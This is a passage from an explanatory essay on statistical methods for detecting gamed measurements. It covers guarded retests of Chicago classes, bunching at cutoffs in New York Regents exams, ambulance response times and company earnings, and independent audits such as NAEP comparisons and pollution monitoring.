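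The suspects with large gains had benefited more from luck, so their scores would fall further without it. The large-gain controls give an idea of how far. In math the two groups had gained almost the same amount, 30.0 points for the suspects and 28.8 for the controls. On the retest the suspects fell by 10.7 points and the controls by 3.3. The controls' fall includes both regression and any loss of effort, so it is a rough ceiling on the two combined.

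The controls are a worse match in reading, where they had gained much less than the suspects, so their slight rise doesn't show how far an honest class with a 28.8-point gain would have fallen. One estimate comes from the math controls, which lost 3.3 points of an 11.9-point lead over the city average, or 28 percent. At that rate, the suspects' 14.5-point reading lead would have shrunk by about 4 points, a quarter of what they actually lost.

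Low effort is also limited in how much it can explain. Jacob and Levitt had not picked the random controls for high scores, so those classes had no unusual luck to lose, and their fall of 2.3 points is a reasonable first estimate of what pupils lose when a test doesn't count. The true loss may be a point or so higher, since all the pupils had also had three or four more weeks of school. To explain the results, effort would have had to drop several times as much in the suspect classes as elsewhere. The controls can't strictly rule this out, because cheating was more common in low-achieving schools, where pupils may have cared less about a test with no consequences. But the large-gain controls and the random controls came from very different parts of the score range, and neither group fell much.

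The link between answer patterns and retest losses is further evidence against both explanations. Classes in the top 1 percent for suspicious answers overall lost 14.2 points more on the retest than classes below the 90th percentile. When Jacob and Levitt compared classes with equal gains, the difference was still 11.9 points. If regression to the mean explained the difference, this comparison should have shrunk it far more, because regression depends on the size of the gain.

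The controls regressed little, even though school rankings are unstable. Among the unsuspected classes, the size of the gain had almost no relationship with the change on the retest. This is probably because the retest used the same pupils, while a school's yearly ranking compares one group of children with the next.

### Loose and guarded retests

Chicago ran only guarded retests, in which outsiders gave the test and kept the answer sheets. In a hypothetical loose retest, the school would give a new version of the test under the original conditions, so anyone who cheated before could cheat again. Pupils have fresh luck on either kind, so both remove the noise that put the class at the top of the list, but only the guarded retest also removes manipulation.

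Let L be a class's lead over the mean, M the part of that lead that comes from cheating, and ρ the reliability of honest scores. If the cheating on a loose retest is the same size as before, then

expected lead on a loose retest = ρ(L − M) + M

expected lead on a guarded retest = ρ(L − M)

and the difference between the two is M. The earlier example, a 15-point lead with a reliability of 0.64, gives these expected leads:

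| Class | Loose retest | Guarded retest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0 |
| 5 of the 15 points from cheating | 11.4 | 6.4 | 5 |

Without a loose retest, an investigator needs a comparison group of honest classes with similar scores, such as the large-gain controls in Chicago. This comparison works, but it underestimates the effect of cheating. On a guarded retest, the cheating class falls only 3.2 points further than the honest one, although cheating had added 5 points. The cheating class needed less luck to reach 15 points, so its score falls less from regression to the mean. In general, the comparison recovers ρM instead of the full effect, M.

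The Chicago math results allow a rough correction for regression. The suspects with large gains fell 7.4 points further than the large-gain controls. If the controls' whole fall was regression, manipulation added nearly 10 points to the suspects' average score. If 2.3 points of that fall came from low effort, it added about 8. Both estimates rest on only 17 control classes. The district also retested suspect classes on all three math sections, so the estimates average over classes that may have cheated on just one.

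Both kinds of retest need a new version of the test. Otherwise, pupils drilled on leaked questions by their teacher would keep their advantage even under close supervision. A new version also removes the advantage from honest coincidences, such as a reading passage on a topic the class had just studied. That advantage is noise, and the controls should show how large it usually is.

In practice, an unguarded retest would be hard to run. If its scores don't count, teachers have no reason to cheat, and if they know the district will compare the scores with those from a guarded retest, they have a good reason not to. If the unguarded retest counts and the guarded one doesn't, pupils will try harder on the one that counts. A better design is to keep the stakes the same and assign guards at random to the official test.

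### Retests in India

Singh (2020), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, came close to that design. Singh randomly assigned more than 2,400 schools in one district of Andhra Pradesh to test fourth graders either on paper, with school staff giving the test, or on tablets brought by an official from outside the school. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Improving administrative data at scale* explains that tablets make copying harder because they show one question at a time, and that teachers can't alter the responses afterward. Independent proctors then gave a paper retest in 117 of the schools.

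Official scores were 16 to 20 percentage points higher than scores on the guarded retest in the paper-test schools, but about equal to them in the tablet schools. Singh had not selected schools for high scores, so luck should average out in both groups. Low effort on the retest would have produced a gap in the tablet schools too. Unfamiliarity with tablets could have hidden part of such a gap by lowering the official scores, but Singh estimated that effect at only a few points.

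The experiment also supports using answer patterns to detect gaming. A method adapted from one used by the Italian testing agency flagged 38 to 43 percent of the paper-test classes and 2 to 5 percent of the tablet classes.

In another state, Madhya Pradesh, *Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh and Berg, 2024) compared the same pupils' answers to the same multiple-choice questions a month apart. On the guarded retest, pupils answered 25.1 percent of the math questions and 37.9 percent of the Hindi questions correctly. Their official results were 38.9 percentage points higher in math and 33.8 points higher in Hindi. The official test carried no formal rewards or penalties for pupils or teachers, though teachers described pressure from officials to report good results.

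The retest was unannounced, so pupils might have tried less or forgotten what they had crammed. Singh and Berg checked this by looking at eighth grade, where the official test came in several versions and teachers at another school graded it. The math gap was about 54 points in seventh grade and roughly half that in eighth. The Hindi gap fell from about 36 points to about 9. Cramming and low effort should affect neighboring grades about equally, so this pattern points to cheating. Observers also made unannounced visits to 51 classrooms during official tests and saw pupils copying in 50 of them.

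Cheating this common would undermine the Chicago design, because the "honest" control classrooms would be cheating too. Singh and Berg avoided the problem by measuring the whole gap between official and guarded scores in a broad sample of schools.

### What a quick retest cannot correct

A gain is the difference between two scores, and the Chicago retest replaced only the later one. Suppose half a class had the flu on test day in 2001 and the class scored 6 points below its real level. If its real level then rose by a normal 15 points, its measured gain would be 21. A retest in 2002 would confirm the 21 points, because the 2002 score accurately measured what the pupils knew. Some of the large-gain controls may have been classes like this. Jacob and Levitt called this control group "good teachers" but conceded that they had not explored whether low scores the year before had produced the gains.

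Cheating in the earlier year has the opposite effect. Measured by the retest, the suspect classrooms with ordinary gains had improved by only 7.8 points in reading and 6.8 in math since 2001, about half the normal amount. The cause may be very poor teaching, or the previous year's teacher may have inflated the 2001 scores. In that case, the new teacher started from a false baseline and may have taught more than these figures suggest. Scores from more years would help with either problem, but only if no one cheated in those years.

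The timing of the retest also made the list of suspects less accurate. Jacob and Levitt didn't yet have the following year's scores, so they had to rely on that year's gain alone, which added more classes that had really improved. They thought this was probably why the suspects with large gains still had an above-average math gain of 19.3 points after the retest. Mistaken suspicions would therefore fall mostly on good teachers, a strong reason to retest a class before accusing anyone.

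### What happened to the teachers

The district investigated 29 classes whose scores had fallen on average by more than a grade equivalent, or about 15 points. This threshold was cautious because no large-gain control had lost more than 7 points in reading. Staff examined erasures on the original answer sheets and visited the schools. Finally, the legal department interviewed pupils and teachers, as Fitzgerald (2003) describes in *Data mining by economist revealed cheating in Chicago schools*.

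Published counts of the punishments differ. In late 2002 The Chicago Reporter wrote that six teachers and an aide at four schools faced dismissal. The board had cleared two of the 14 schools it investigated and was still looking into five. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, wrote that the six teachers had already been fired. Fitzgerald later counted four teachers and an aide fired and two principals reprimanded. Duncan recalled in the Freakonomics interview that almost nobody contested the evidence and that teachers mostly just resigned, which may explain some of the difference.

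Even the highest of these counts is small compared with 29 classes. A retest can show that a class's official score was too high, but it can't identify which of the staff who handled the answer sheets raised it. At two schools, the retests suggested that administrators had cheated.

In Education Next, Jacob and Levitt reported that a preliminary look at the 2003 scores suggested cheating had declined. Punishment may have deterred some teachers, though others could have learned to avoid the patterns the method detects.

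## Why does a pile-up of scores just above a cutoff point to manipulation?

When a reward depends on reaching a fixed mark, investigators can sometimes find manipulation in the scores they already have, without the money, staff and cooperation from schools that a guarded retest requires. If the pass mark is 65 and far more pupils score 65 than 64, luck is a poor explanation, because luck doesn't depend on where officials set the pass mark.

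### Why noise leaves no jump

Noise blurs a distribution of scores. Without manipulation, the density of scores at a value x is an average of the density of true performance around x, weighted by how likely each error is:

f_X(x) = ∫ f_T(t) f_E(x − t) dt

Suppose the cutoff is 65 and a school coaches 1,000 pupils until the true level of each is exactly 65. If noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 6 points, only about 66 pupils would score 65, and almost as many would score 64, so the coaching wouldn't produce a jump at the cutoff. Regression to the mean can't produce one either, since pupils who score 64 and 65 have had nearly the same luck on average.

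Without manipulation, about half the scores very close to a cutoff should fall on each side. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) builds a test on this idea for rules that combine several scores. For a single score, *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018) tests for a break in the density at the cutoff. The result of this test, like those of similar tests, can depend on how wide a band of scores the analyst uses.

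### Measuring the pile-up

To estimate how many scores someone moved, analysts first mark off a window around the cutoff where manipulation could have changed the counts. They fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the counts outside the window and extend it across. Then they subtract:

excess = sum of (actual − predicted) from the cutoff to the top of the window

gap = sum of (predicted − actual) from the bottom of the window to just below the cutoff

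Suppose the pass mark is 65 and the curve predicts 1,000 pupils at each score from 60 to 65. The actual counts are 600 at each score from 60 to 64, and 3,000 at 65. The five scores below the pass mark are short by 5 × 400 = 2,000 pupils, and the pass mark has 2,000 more than predicted, so it looks as if someone raised 40 percent of the near-misses to 65. Chance typically moves a count of 1,000 by only about 30.

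A spike without a matching gap may come from the way raw scores convert to final scores rather than from manipulation. On one New York science exam in June 2004, two raw scores converted to a final score of 77, while only one converted to 76 and one to 78. As a result, 1,820 exams received a 77, compared with 915 and 917 for the scores on either side.

The predicted curve is the method's weak point because nobody observes what the scores would have been without manipulation. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) examines the related problem of using the size of a pile-up to infer how strongly people respond to an incentive. Assuming a smooth underlying distribution is not enough to determine the answer, and people who would have been at the threshold anyway can look like people who moved there. Whole-number scores cause another difficulty because many standard tests assume a continuous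 score. According to *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026), that assumption is hard to justify in most applications.

One way to check whether a pile-up reflects manipulation is to run the same calculation where nobody has a reason to cheat. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) studies Colombian public purchasing, where a suspicious number of contracts are valued just below the threshold for a tender. The same calculation should show no pile-up among purchasing procedures that have no value limit. The threshold also changes every January, which helps to separate manipulation from a preference for round numbers.

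### The New York Regents exams

New York's high school Regents exams are scored from 0 to 100. In the early 2000s, pupils needed at least 55 in five core subjects for the basic diploma and 65 for the more prestigious Regents diploma. Teachers at the pupil's own school graded the exams, including essays and other open questions that call for judgment. In math and science, the rules required them to regrade any exam that scored between 60 and 64.

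In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) analyzed about 1.6 million core exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. They could determine in advance the window of scores where manipulation might appear, using the rescoring rules and the effect of one extra point on an open question. In English, an extra essay point usually added four points to the final score and could turn a 63 into a 67, so the window had to extend past the cutoff of 65.

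They estimate that teachers raised 5.7 percent of all core exams over a cutoff, or 43.9 percent of the exams in the window. The window includes some scores that passed without help, so the share of near-misses raised was probably higher. The gap below the cutoff and the excess above it matched almost one for one across exams. Andrews (2016), writing for Stanford's Graduate School of Education, reports that pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

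Several innocent explanations for the pile-up fail. Pupils couldn't aim for exactly 65, because only graders had the charts that converted raw points into final scores. Pupils retaking the exam until they passed can't explain it either, because Dee and colleagues used only first attempts. Honest rescoring would have lowered some scores as well as raising others, leaving a surplus below the rescoring range, but they found no surplus just below 50. The city's younger pupils also took tests with important cutoffs, but the state graded those tests centrally, and the scores showed no jump.

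The strongest evidence came when the grading rules changed. In February 2011 the Wall Street Journal published an exposé, and in May the state ordered schools to stop rescoring exams that fell just short. The next year, 164 of the city's 330 high schools joined a pilot program that sent their June exams to central sites for grading. The table shows the estimated share of exams in the window around 65 whose scores teachers raised.

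| June exams | Grading rules | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Local grading with rescoring | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Local grading, no rescoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central grading in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Central grading everywhere | None found | None found |

The bad publicity may explain some of the fall in 2011, but it can't easily explain the 2012 results. By then both groups of schools had been through the same publicity and the same ban on rescoring, yet the pile-up vanished only where outsiders did the grading. The city didn't assign schools to the pilot at random, but the two groups had similar earlier test scores. No school tried central grading without the ban, so we don't know whether that would have worked.

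### Why the teachers did it

Dee and colleagues found little evidence that schools raised scores to protect their ratings or that teachers did so to earn bonuses. Teachers raised 60.0 percent of the exams in the window in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city accountability systems began, compared with 42.4 percent from 2008 to 2010. Schools that the city had graded D or F raised 43.4 percent, and schools with an A or B raised 42.1 percent. In a randomized experiment that offered schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets, the schools eligible for bonuses raised a slightly smaller share than the control schools, 41.3 percent compared with 44.2 percent.

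Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers probably raised scores to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing, and that this had become a cultural norm. They infer this partly by ruling out other explanations, because they had no data on who graded each exam. But manipulation did seem to be a habit of particular groups of teachers. Schools' manipulation rates on the two history exams, which the same teachers probably graded, had a correlation of 0.78, while most other pairs of subjects were only weakly correlated. Manipulation also persisted much more where the same teachers stayed.

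Raising the scores was still gaming, because the pupils had not learned more. It also did not help every pupil. Using a difference-in-differences design, Dee and colleagues estimate that a raised score made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 points less likely to complete the coursework for an advanced diploma. Some pupils whose failing scores were left unchanged had to study the material again and were better prepared for harder courses.

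The finding about motive shows that comparing strong incentives with weak ones can fail to detect gaming. Teachers were altering scores in schools across New York City, but that comparison would have found almost nothing because the stakes that mattered were the pupils', which were much the same everywhere.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

From 2002 to 2005 the English government rated each ambulance trust, the public body that runs a local ambulance service, from zero to three stars. One key target was to reach 75 percent of "category A" calls, which may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The government publicly named zero-star trusts as failing, and their chief executives could lose their jobs.

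*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes what the health inspectorate found in ambulance trusts' recorded response times. When staff record times honestly, the number of calls declines unevenly as response times get longer, with no obvious jump at the eight-minute target. In about a third of trusts, staff had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to less. One trust had a dramatic spike at eight minutes. Another had a spike at every minute because staff rounded times to the nearest minute, which had nothing to do with the target.

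Where the jump was clear, the inspectors fitted a line to the counts between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict the number of calls between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the cases they judged significant, the actual number was outside the 95 percent prediction interval. This works for detecting a jump but probably exaggerates its size, since any falsified times just under eight minutes also raise the line. The Regents method avoids this by leaving the suspect scores out of the fit.

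The inspectors estimated that the corrections improved a trust's reported performance by at most 6 percent. Reported performance had improved by up to 20 percent since 1999, so Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the improvement was real. That conclusion holds only if other kinds of gaming had little effect, and they had serious doubts about how trusts decided which calls belonged in category A.

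### The dispute over company earnings

The same test is harder to interpret in company accounts. In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found unusually few companies with small losses and unusually many with small profits. They took this as evidence that managers adjust earnings to avoid reporting a loss.

Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, objected that researchers' own choices affect the shape of the distribution. One choice is to scale earnings, for example by dividing them by share price, so that companies of different sizes are comparable. Suppose one company loses 5 cents a share and its shares cost $2, while another earns 5 cents a share and its shares cost $5. The scaled figures are −2.5 percent and +1 percent. If investors generally pay less for loss-making companies, scaling pushes small losses away from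 zero and leaves a gap that no manager created. Sample selection could also create a gap if, for example, a database of companies that analysts follow omits more small losses than small profits. When Durtschi and Easton looked at unscaled earnings, the gap disappeared.

Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that the gap was still there but hidden by the new design. Durtschi and Easton had counted earnings in steps of $100,000 for every company. In Burgstahler and Chuk's data, the median market value was $7.5 million in the smallest quarter of companies and almost $2 billion in the largest. A big company can probably shift its earnings by far more than $100,000, which spreads the gap over many steps, while a tiny company's managers may be unable to shift earnings by that much. When Burgstahler and Chuk made the steps roughly proportional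 to company size, from $20,000 to $2.5 million, the distribution of unscaled earnings jumped clearly at zero in the three larger quarters. The result for the smallest quarter was inconclusive because its distribution peaks just above zero.

Two further findings are hard to explain by scaling. Earnings per share also pile up at multiples of 10 cents, especially at $1.00. Burgstahler and Chuk cite research by Gilliam and colleagues showing that the gap at zero disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law on company reporting, although the supposed statistical causes had not changed. *An alternative approach to detect earnings management* (Degiannakis and colleagues, 2023) uses a different test and also supports Burgstahler and Dichev.

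The replies seem more convincing, at least on scaling. Still, a researcher can make the gap appear or vanish by changing the width of the steps, so the choice of width needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result. Burgstahler and Chuk based theirs on earlier studies and on the size of error that auditors tolerate. They count real business decisions, as well as accounting choices, as earnings management. For example, a company that postpones some spending in December to stay in profit adds to the pile-up without making a false entry in its books.

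### What the test misses

A pile-up reveals only manipulation aimed at the cutoff. If teachers added three points to every exam, the whole distribution would shift but stay smooth. Dee and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a uniform bias like this from real differences in ability, so their figures cover only the extra manipulation near the pass mark.

In 2006 an audit found that six of 31 ambulance trusts had failed to record response times accurately, and some had not started the clock as soon as the call came in. If a trust starts every clock 30 seconds late, it records a response of 8 minutes 20 seconds as 7 minutes 50 seconds, but every other time also falls by 30 seconds, so no jump appears at eight minutes.

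Honest effort can create a pile-up without any false records. According to the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services*, the response-time target led trusts to send more vehicles than necessary and stand the extra ones down. This was wasteful, but the first vehicle may have arrived sooner. Effort can produce a pile-up when people can see how close they are to the cutoff and still change the outcome. Dispatchers can do this during a call and managers can do it before the end of the financial year, but a pupil sitting a Regents exam can't.

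Ambulance crews can't time their arrival to the second, so real effort should produce a broad bulge below eight minutes. A narrow spike suggests that someone edited the times, but auditors need the underlying records to be sure. The inspectorate's analysis had placed the Wiltshire ambulance service among the worst offenders. A later audit found that its control room staff had manually changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, well after the inspectorate had reported the problem.

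## What can an independent measure show that a retest cannot?

An investigator needs an independent measure to learn whether a school's pupils know more of the subject or have only been drilled in the topics and question formats that one test uses most often. A pile-up test detects manipulation only near a cutoff, and a guarded retest detects only gains that disappear on another version of the same test, so neither would reveal the drilling. The independent measure must cover the same quality as the original test, carry no reward, and lie outside the control of the people being judged.

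### The logic of an audit

If true performance has risen, scores on an independent measure should rise too. Let ΔA be the average gain on the rewarded test and ΔB the average gain on the independent one, in the same units. If ΔT is the gain in true performance and ΔM the increase in manipulation, then on average

ΔA = ΔT + ΔM

ΔB = ΔT

ΔA − ΔB = ΔM

The difference is the score inflation.

Noise averages out of this comparison only if the investigator didn't choose the schools by their scores. Prizewinning schools regress toward the mean on an audit just as they do on a retest, so an investigator who audits only those schools will find apparent inflation even if none of them gamed the test.

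The equations also assume that both tests measure the same mix of skills, which no two tests do exactly. Suppose a rewarded math test is 80 percent computation and 20 percent problem solving, while the audit is half and half. Teachers shift their lessons toward computation, and pupils gain 10 points in computation and lose 10 in problem solving. The rewarded score rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, and the audit score doesn't change. Those 6 points are all inflation if the state values both skills equally, but if it values computation four times as much, they are a real gain that doesn't show up in the audit score. The scores are the same either way, so the investigator first has to decide what the test is meant to measure.

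### A district that changed tests

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, carried out an audit of this kind in a large, poor, unnamed urban school district. Through 1986, its third graders took a commercial multiple-choice exam, "Test C." From 1987 they took a similar one, "Test B." In math, the median school scored 4.25 grade equivalents on Test C in 1986 and 3.7 on Test B the next year, partly because Test B compared pupils with a more recent and stronger national sample. By 1990 the median on Test B had risen to 4.3.

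That year the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 third graders in 36 schools. After adjustment to newer national norms, the median school scored 3.7, about six months of schooling below its result on Test B. Among the about 750 pupils with scores on both tests, the median math score was at the 67th national percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

A retest would not have revealed the gap between Test B and Test C. A smaller group of about 135 pupils took a second version of Test B a few weeks after the official one, and their median math score was at the 78th percentile both times. Low effort is also an unlikely explanation for the poor scores on Test C, because the second version of Test B did not count for anything either, and the median score on it did not fall. Practice on the official exam could have hidden some loss of effort on the second version, but that practice would have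 had to raise scores by roughly 16 percentile points to explain the gap.

Koretz and colleagues also built a test that matched Test B's content but not its format, with open-ended questions and some multiple-choice questions that had more than one right answer. Such questions are harder, so the researchers calibrated the test in two other districts where pupils weren't preparing for Test B under pressure. Pupils in the audited district still scored lower on the new test than on Test B, by 15 percentile points in math and 7 in reading. Since both tests covered the same topics, a difference in topics can't easily explain the gap.

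The reading results were less consistent. The median pupil did about as well on Test C as on Test B. But the median school's reading score on Test B had risen by only one month since 1987, so there was little recent gain to inflate.

The median school's Test C score fell by about four months between 1986 and 1990, before any adjustment for norms, but this does not establish that pupils knew less math in 1990. Schools were preparing for Test C in 1986, so the earlier score may have been inflated too.

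*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an essay critical of this line of research, objects that the evidence for inflation is thin and that this study relies on an unidentified district and unidentified tests. The secrecy prevents anyone from repeating the study, but it also reflects how hard such audits are to arrange. Another district withdrew weeks before testing, citing the political risk of being identified. Later researchers mostly avoided the problem by using public data.

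### State tests against a national one

The usual audit for American state tests is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal exam given to a sample of pupils. Trained outsiders usually administer it. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the exam can cover far more of a subject than one pupil could get through. Because it produces no scores for individual pupils or schools, teachers have little reason to drill for it.

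In the 1990s Texas reported such large gains on its own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), that people called them the "Texas miracle." *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared them with the state's NAEP results. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color, roughly in line with the national gains. On TAAS, the gains by racial group ranged from 0.31 to 0.49.

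Fourth-grade math was an exception to the unremarkable NAEP record. NAEP scores there rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, well above the national trend, so at least some of the improvement was probably real. The TAAS gains were larger, but the comparison is less exact because the NAEP gains cover 1992 to 1996 and the TAAS gains cover 1994 to 1998.

The two exams also showed opposite trends in the gap between black and white pupils. On NAEP, white fourth graders in 1998 were one standard deviation ahead of black fourth graders in reading, slightly more than in 1994. On TAAS, the gap was about half as large and shrinking fast. Some of that difference may have arisen without gaming. TAAS was easy enough that some pupils got nearly everything right and had no room to improve, which narrows any gap between high and low scorers.

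Klein and colleagues had become suspicious because of a smaller study, in which they gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. For individual pupils, TAAS math scores had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on an open-ended math test. Comparing school averages normally strengthens such a correlation, because averaging removes noise. In this study, the correlation fell to 0.02 for school averages, while the school averages on the three other tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another. If some schools drilled much harder for TAAS than others, their TAAS averages would reflect the drilling as well as pupils' math skills. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that twenty schools from one part of the state are a weak basis for a general claim, but even the top of a generous margin of error, about 0.46, is well below the correlations among the other tests.

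Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* replied that it is unsurprising for pupils to improve more on a test aligned with their state's curriculum than on a generic one. This is a fair objection to treating the whole gap as inflation. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, accept a version of it. They argue that even meaningful gains carry over incompletely, so a simple comparison of two trends is useful only when the disparity is very large. The Texas disparity in fourth-grade reading is probably large enough, since TAAS scores rose at least twice as much as NAEP scores in a subject that should not differ greatly between Texas and the rest of the country.

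Kentucky had also reported large gains on its state test. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Koretz and Barron (1998) examined whether those gains reflected real learning, and Klein and colleagues cite their work among the studies that found score inflation. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (2007), Jacob found considerable inflation in several states, including some with quite different testing systems.

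More recent gaps are smaller. reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, matched 628 two-year changes in state test scores from 2009 to 2024 with NAEP changes for the same state, grade and subject, leaving out the pandemic years. The average gain was 0.05 standard deviations larger on the state tests than on NAEP, compared with 0.08 in an earlier study of 26 states for 2003 to 2005. *Two Watches* also estimates a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between the two trends after allowing for error in both tests, so state scores are still quite informative about real change.

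Their figures also show how noisy an audit can be. A two-year NAEP change for one state and subject has a reliability of only 0.45, and its typical error is about 0.047 standard deviations, almost as large as the average gap. State trends also contain error, mainly because each year's test has different questions and the testing agency must put the scores on a common scale. By their estimate, this adds a typical error of about 0.06 to a two-year change. An official who saw a gap of 0.05 in one state over two years could conclude nothing from it, and even a gap of 0.10 could easily be chance. The average over hundreds of comparisons is much more precise.

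Noise on this scale could not have produced the Texas results. If TAAS was about as noisy as these later tests, chance would typically have shifted a four-year change by about 0.09 standard deviations, while the reported reading gains were 0.31 to 0.49.

### Rewards that raised only the rewarded score

A gap between two measures is more informative when records show that it opened after an incentive was introduced. When Chicago's accountability program began, the city's pupils were taking two exams, the Iowa test, which now carried the program's penalties, and a low-stakes state exam. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, used pupils' records going back to 1990 to project how Iowa scores would have changed without the program. Reading and math scores on the Iowa test rose sharply relative to both that projection and the changes in other large Midwestern cities. Scores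 on the state exam showed no comparable jump.

Altered answer sheets can't account for much of this, because cheating was far too rare to shift the citywide average. So a guarded retest of the whole city would have reproduced most of the Iowa gains, apart from any drop caused by students trying less hard, and officials might have taken those gains for broad improvement.

The economists Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer studied the same question in a randomized trial in Kenya, published in 2010. Primary schools chosen by lottery could win prizes for their teachers based on pupils' exam scores. Scores rose on the exams that determined the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers ran more test preparation sessions, but they didn't come to work more often or assign more homework. Because a lottery decided which schools took part, neither regression to the mean nor a change in the mix of pupils is likely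 to explain the result.

### What a gap leaves open

A gap between two measures can have several causes. For each cause, the table shows what investigators would expect to find if they followed up a gain on the rewarded test with a guarded retest, an independent measure and an analysis of individual questions.

| Cause of the gain | Guarded retest | Independent measure | Individual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
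| Broad learning | Gain stays | Gain stays | Improvement in most skills |
| Altered answers | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Little relation to what pupils know |
| Drilling in the test's topics or formats | Gain stays | Gain mostly disappears | Improvement where the test repeats itself |
| More effort on test day | Gain disappears if the retest doesn't count | Gain disappears | Most improvement near the end |
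| Real learning of topics the audit leaves out | Gain stays | Gain disappears | Improvement in those topics |

Giving the same pupils both a guarded retest and an independent test separates a gain into three parts. Suppose their official scores rise by 12 points, but the gain is 9 on the retest and 4 on the independent test. The 3 points lost on the retest came from tampering, luck or extra effort. Another 5 points come from skills that pupils can show only on the official type of test, and the remaining 4 carry over to the independent test.

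Drilling and omitted topics have nearly the same pattern in the table, and further testing cannot fully separate them, because the difference depends on what the test was for. Koretz (2008) makes this point in *Measuring Up* about "alignment," the policy of matching lessons to the state's standards and tests. He calls alignment a form of reallocation, although many educators regard it as protection against inflation. In his account, time spent on one topic is taken from another, and scores become inflated if the neglected topic is also an important part of the subject.

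Coaching in test-taking tricks is easier to judge. Koretz's example is a commercial guide that urged pupils to eliminate wrong answers instead of finding the right one. A pupil who answers equation questions this way knows less about equations than the score suggests, even though equations are on the test, whereas a pupil who has spent too long on equations does know them, and the score is misleading only about the rest of mathematics. An audit that covers the same topics in a different format, like the one Koretz and colleagues built in 1991, can detect coaching but not the neglect of topics that neither test includes.

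### Narrowing the possibilities

Comparing the gap in scores before and after the reward eliminates some of these explanations. If one test simply covers different material, or if pupils never try very hard on the unrewarded one, the gap should exist before the reward and stay about the same afterward. Suppose pupils score 2 points higher on test A than on test B before a bonus for test A begins, and 9 points higher two years later. A constant difference in content or effort can explain the first 2 points, but the other 7 came from something that changed, such as cheating, a shift in teaching or greater effort on test A.

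Klein and colleagues use this reasoning to defend NAEP. Pupils may well try less on it than on TAAS, but if they tried equally little in 1994 and 1998, their lack of effort doesn't affect the NAEP gain between those years. This argument doesn't rule out an increase in effort on the rewarded test, TAAS.

It is uncertain how much pupils' effort affects their scores. *Raising the Stakes of Test Administration* compared pupils who answered NAEP questions as part of a 1992 test with higher stakes with pupils who took the ordinary NAEP in 1990. The 1992 pupils scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on one set of questions, but there was no significant difference on another. They had also had two or three more months of teaching, so effort may not explain all of the 0.18 difference.

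Scores on individual questions can show where a gain came from. In Chicago, Jacob found that in math, pupils improved most on computation and number concepts, which the Iowa test emphasizes, and little if at all on estimation, interpreting data or problems with several steps. Broad learning should have improved those skills too. In reading, pupils improved about equally across skills but most on the questions at the end of the exam, even after allowing for difficulty, which suggests they kept working for longer. Encouraging a child to finish the test isn't cheating, and the higher score may be a better record of what the child knows. But the gain isn't new learning, so it would be wrong to credit it to better teaching.

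Koretz and McCaffrey (2005) explored a more formal version of this method. It starts from a standard check for questions that are unusually easy or hard for one group compared with other pupils of the same overall ability. If pupils in a state suddenly find a few kinds of question easier than their general progress would predict, their teachers may have concentrated on those kinds. Koretz and McCaffrey tried this on eighth-grade NAEP math questions from 1990 to 2000, comparing five states with large gains and five with small ones. Like the other methods, it can find narrow improvement, but someone still has to judge whether that improvement was what the state wanted.

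### Audits of pollution readings

A school can dispute whether NAEP covers the right mathematics. Such disputes over content mostly disappear when the measured quantity is physical, because two instruments that measure dust in the same air should agree.

In China, local officials had an interest in reporting clean air, and the government later replaced manual reporting with automatic monitors. Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022) compared the readings just before and after the switch. Reported pollution jumped when automation began and stayed higher. Because cities switched on different dates and the jumps followed those dates, a change in the national economy or an unusual winter is a poor explanation. The most plausible explanation is that officials had been underreporting, although a new instrument can also differ from an old one for technical reasons.

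In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a way to make emissions audits more independent in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to be audited, but they chose and paid their own auditors. Repeat measurements showed that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The ordinary audits had failed because the plants controlled the auditors' income, even though the auditors were outsiders.

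### Why an audit wears out

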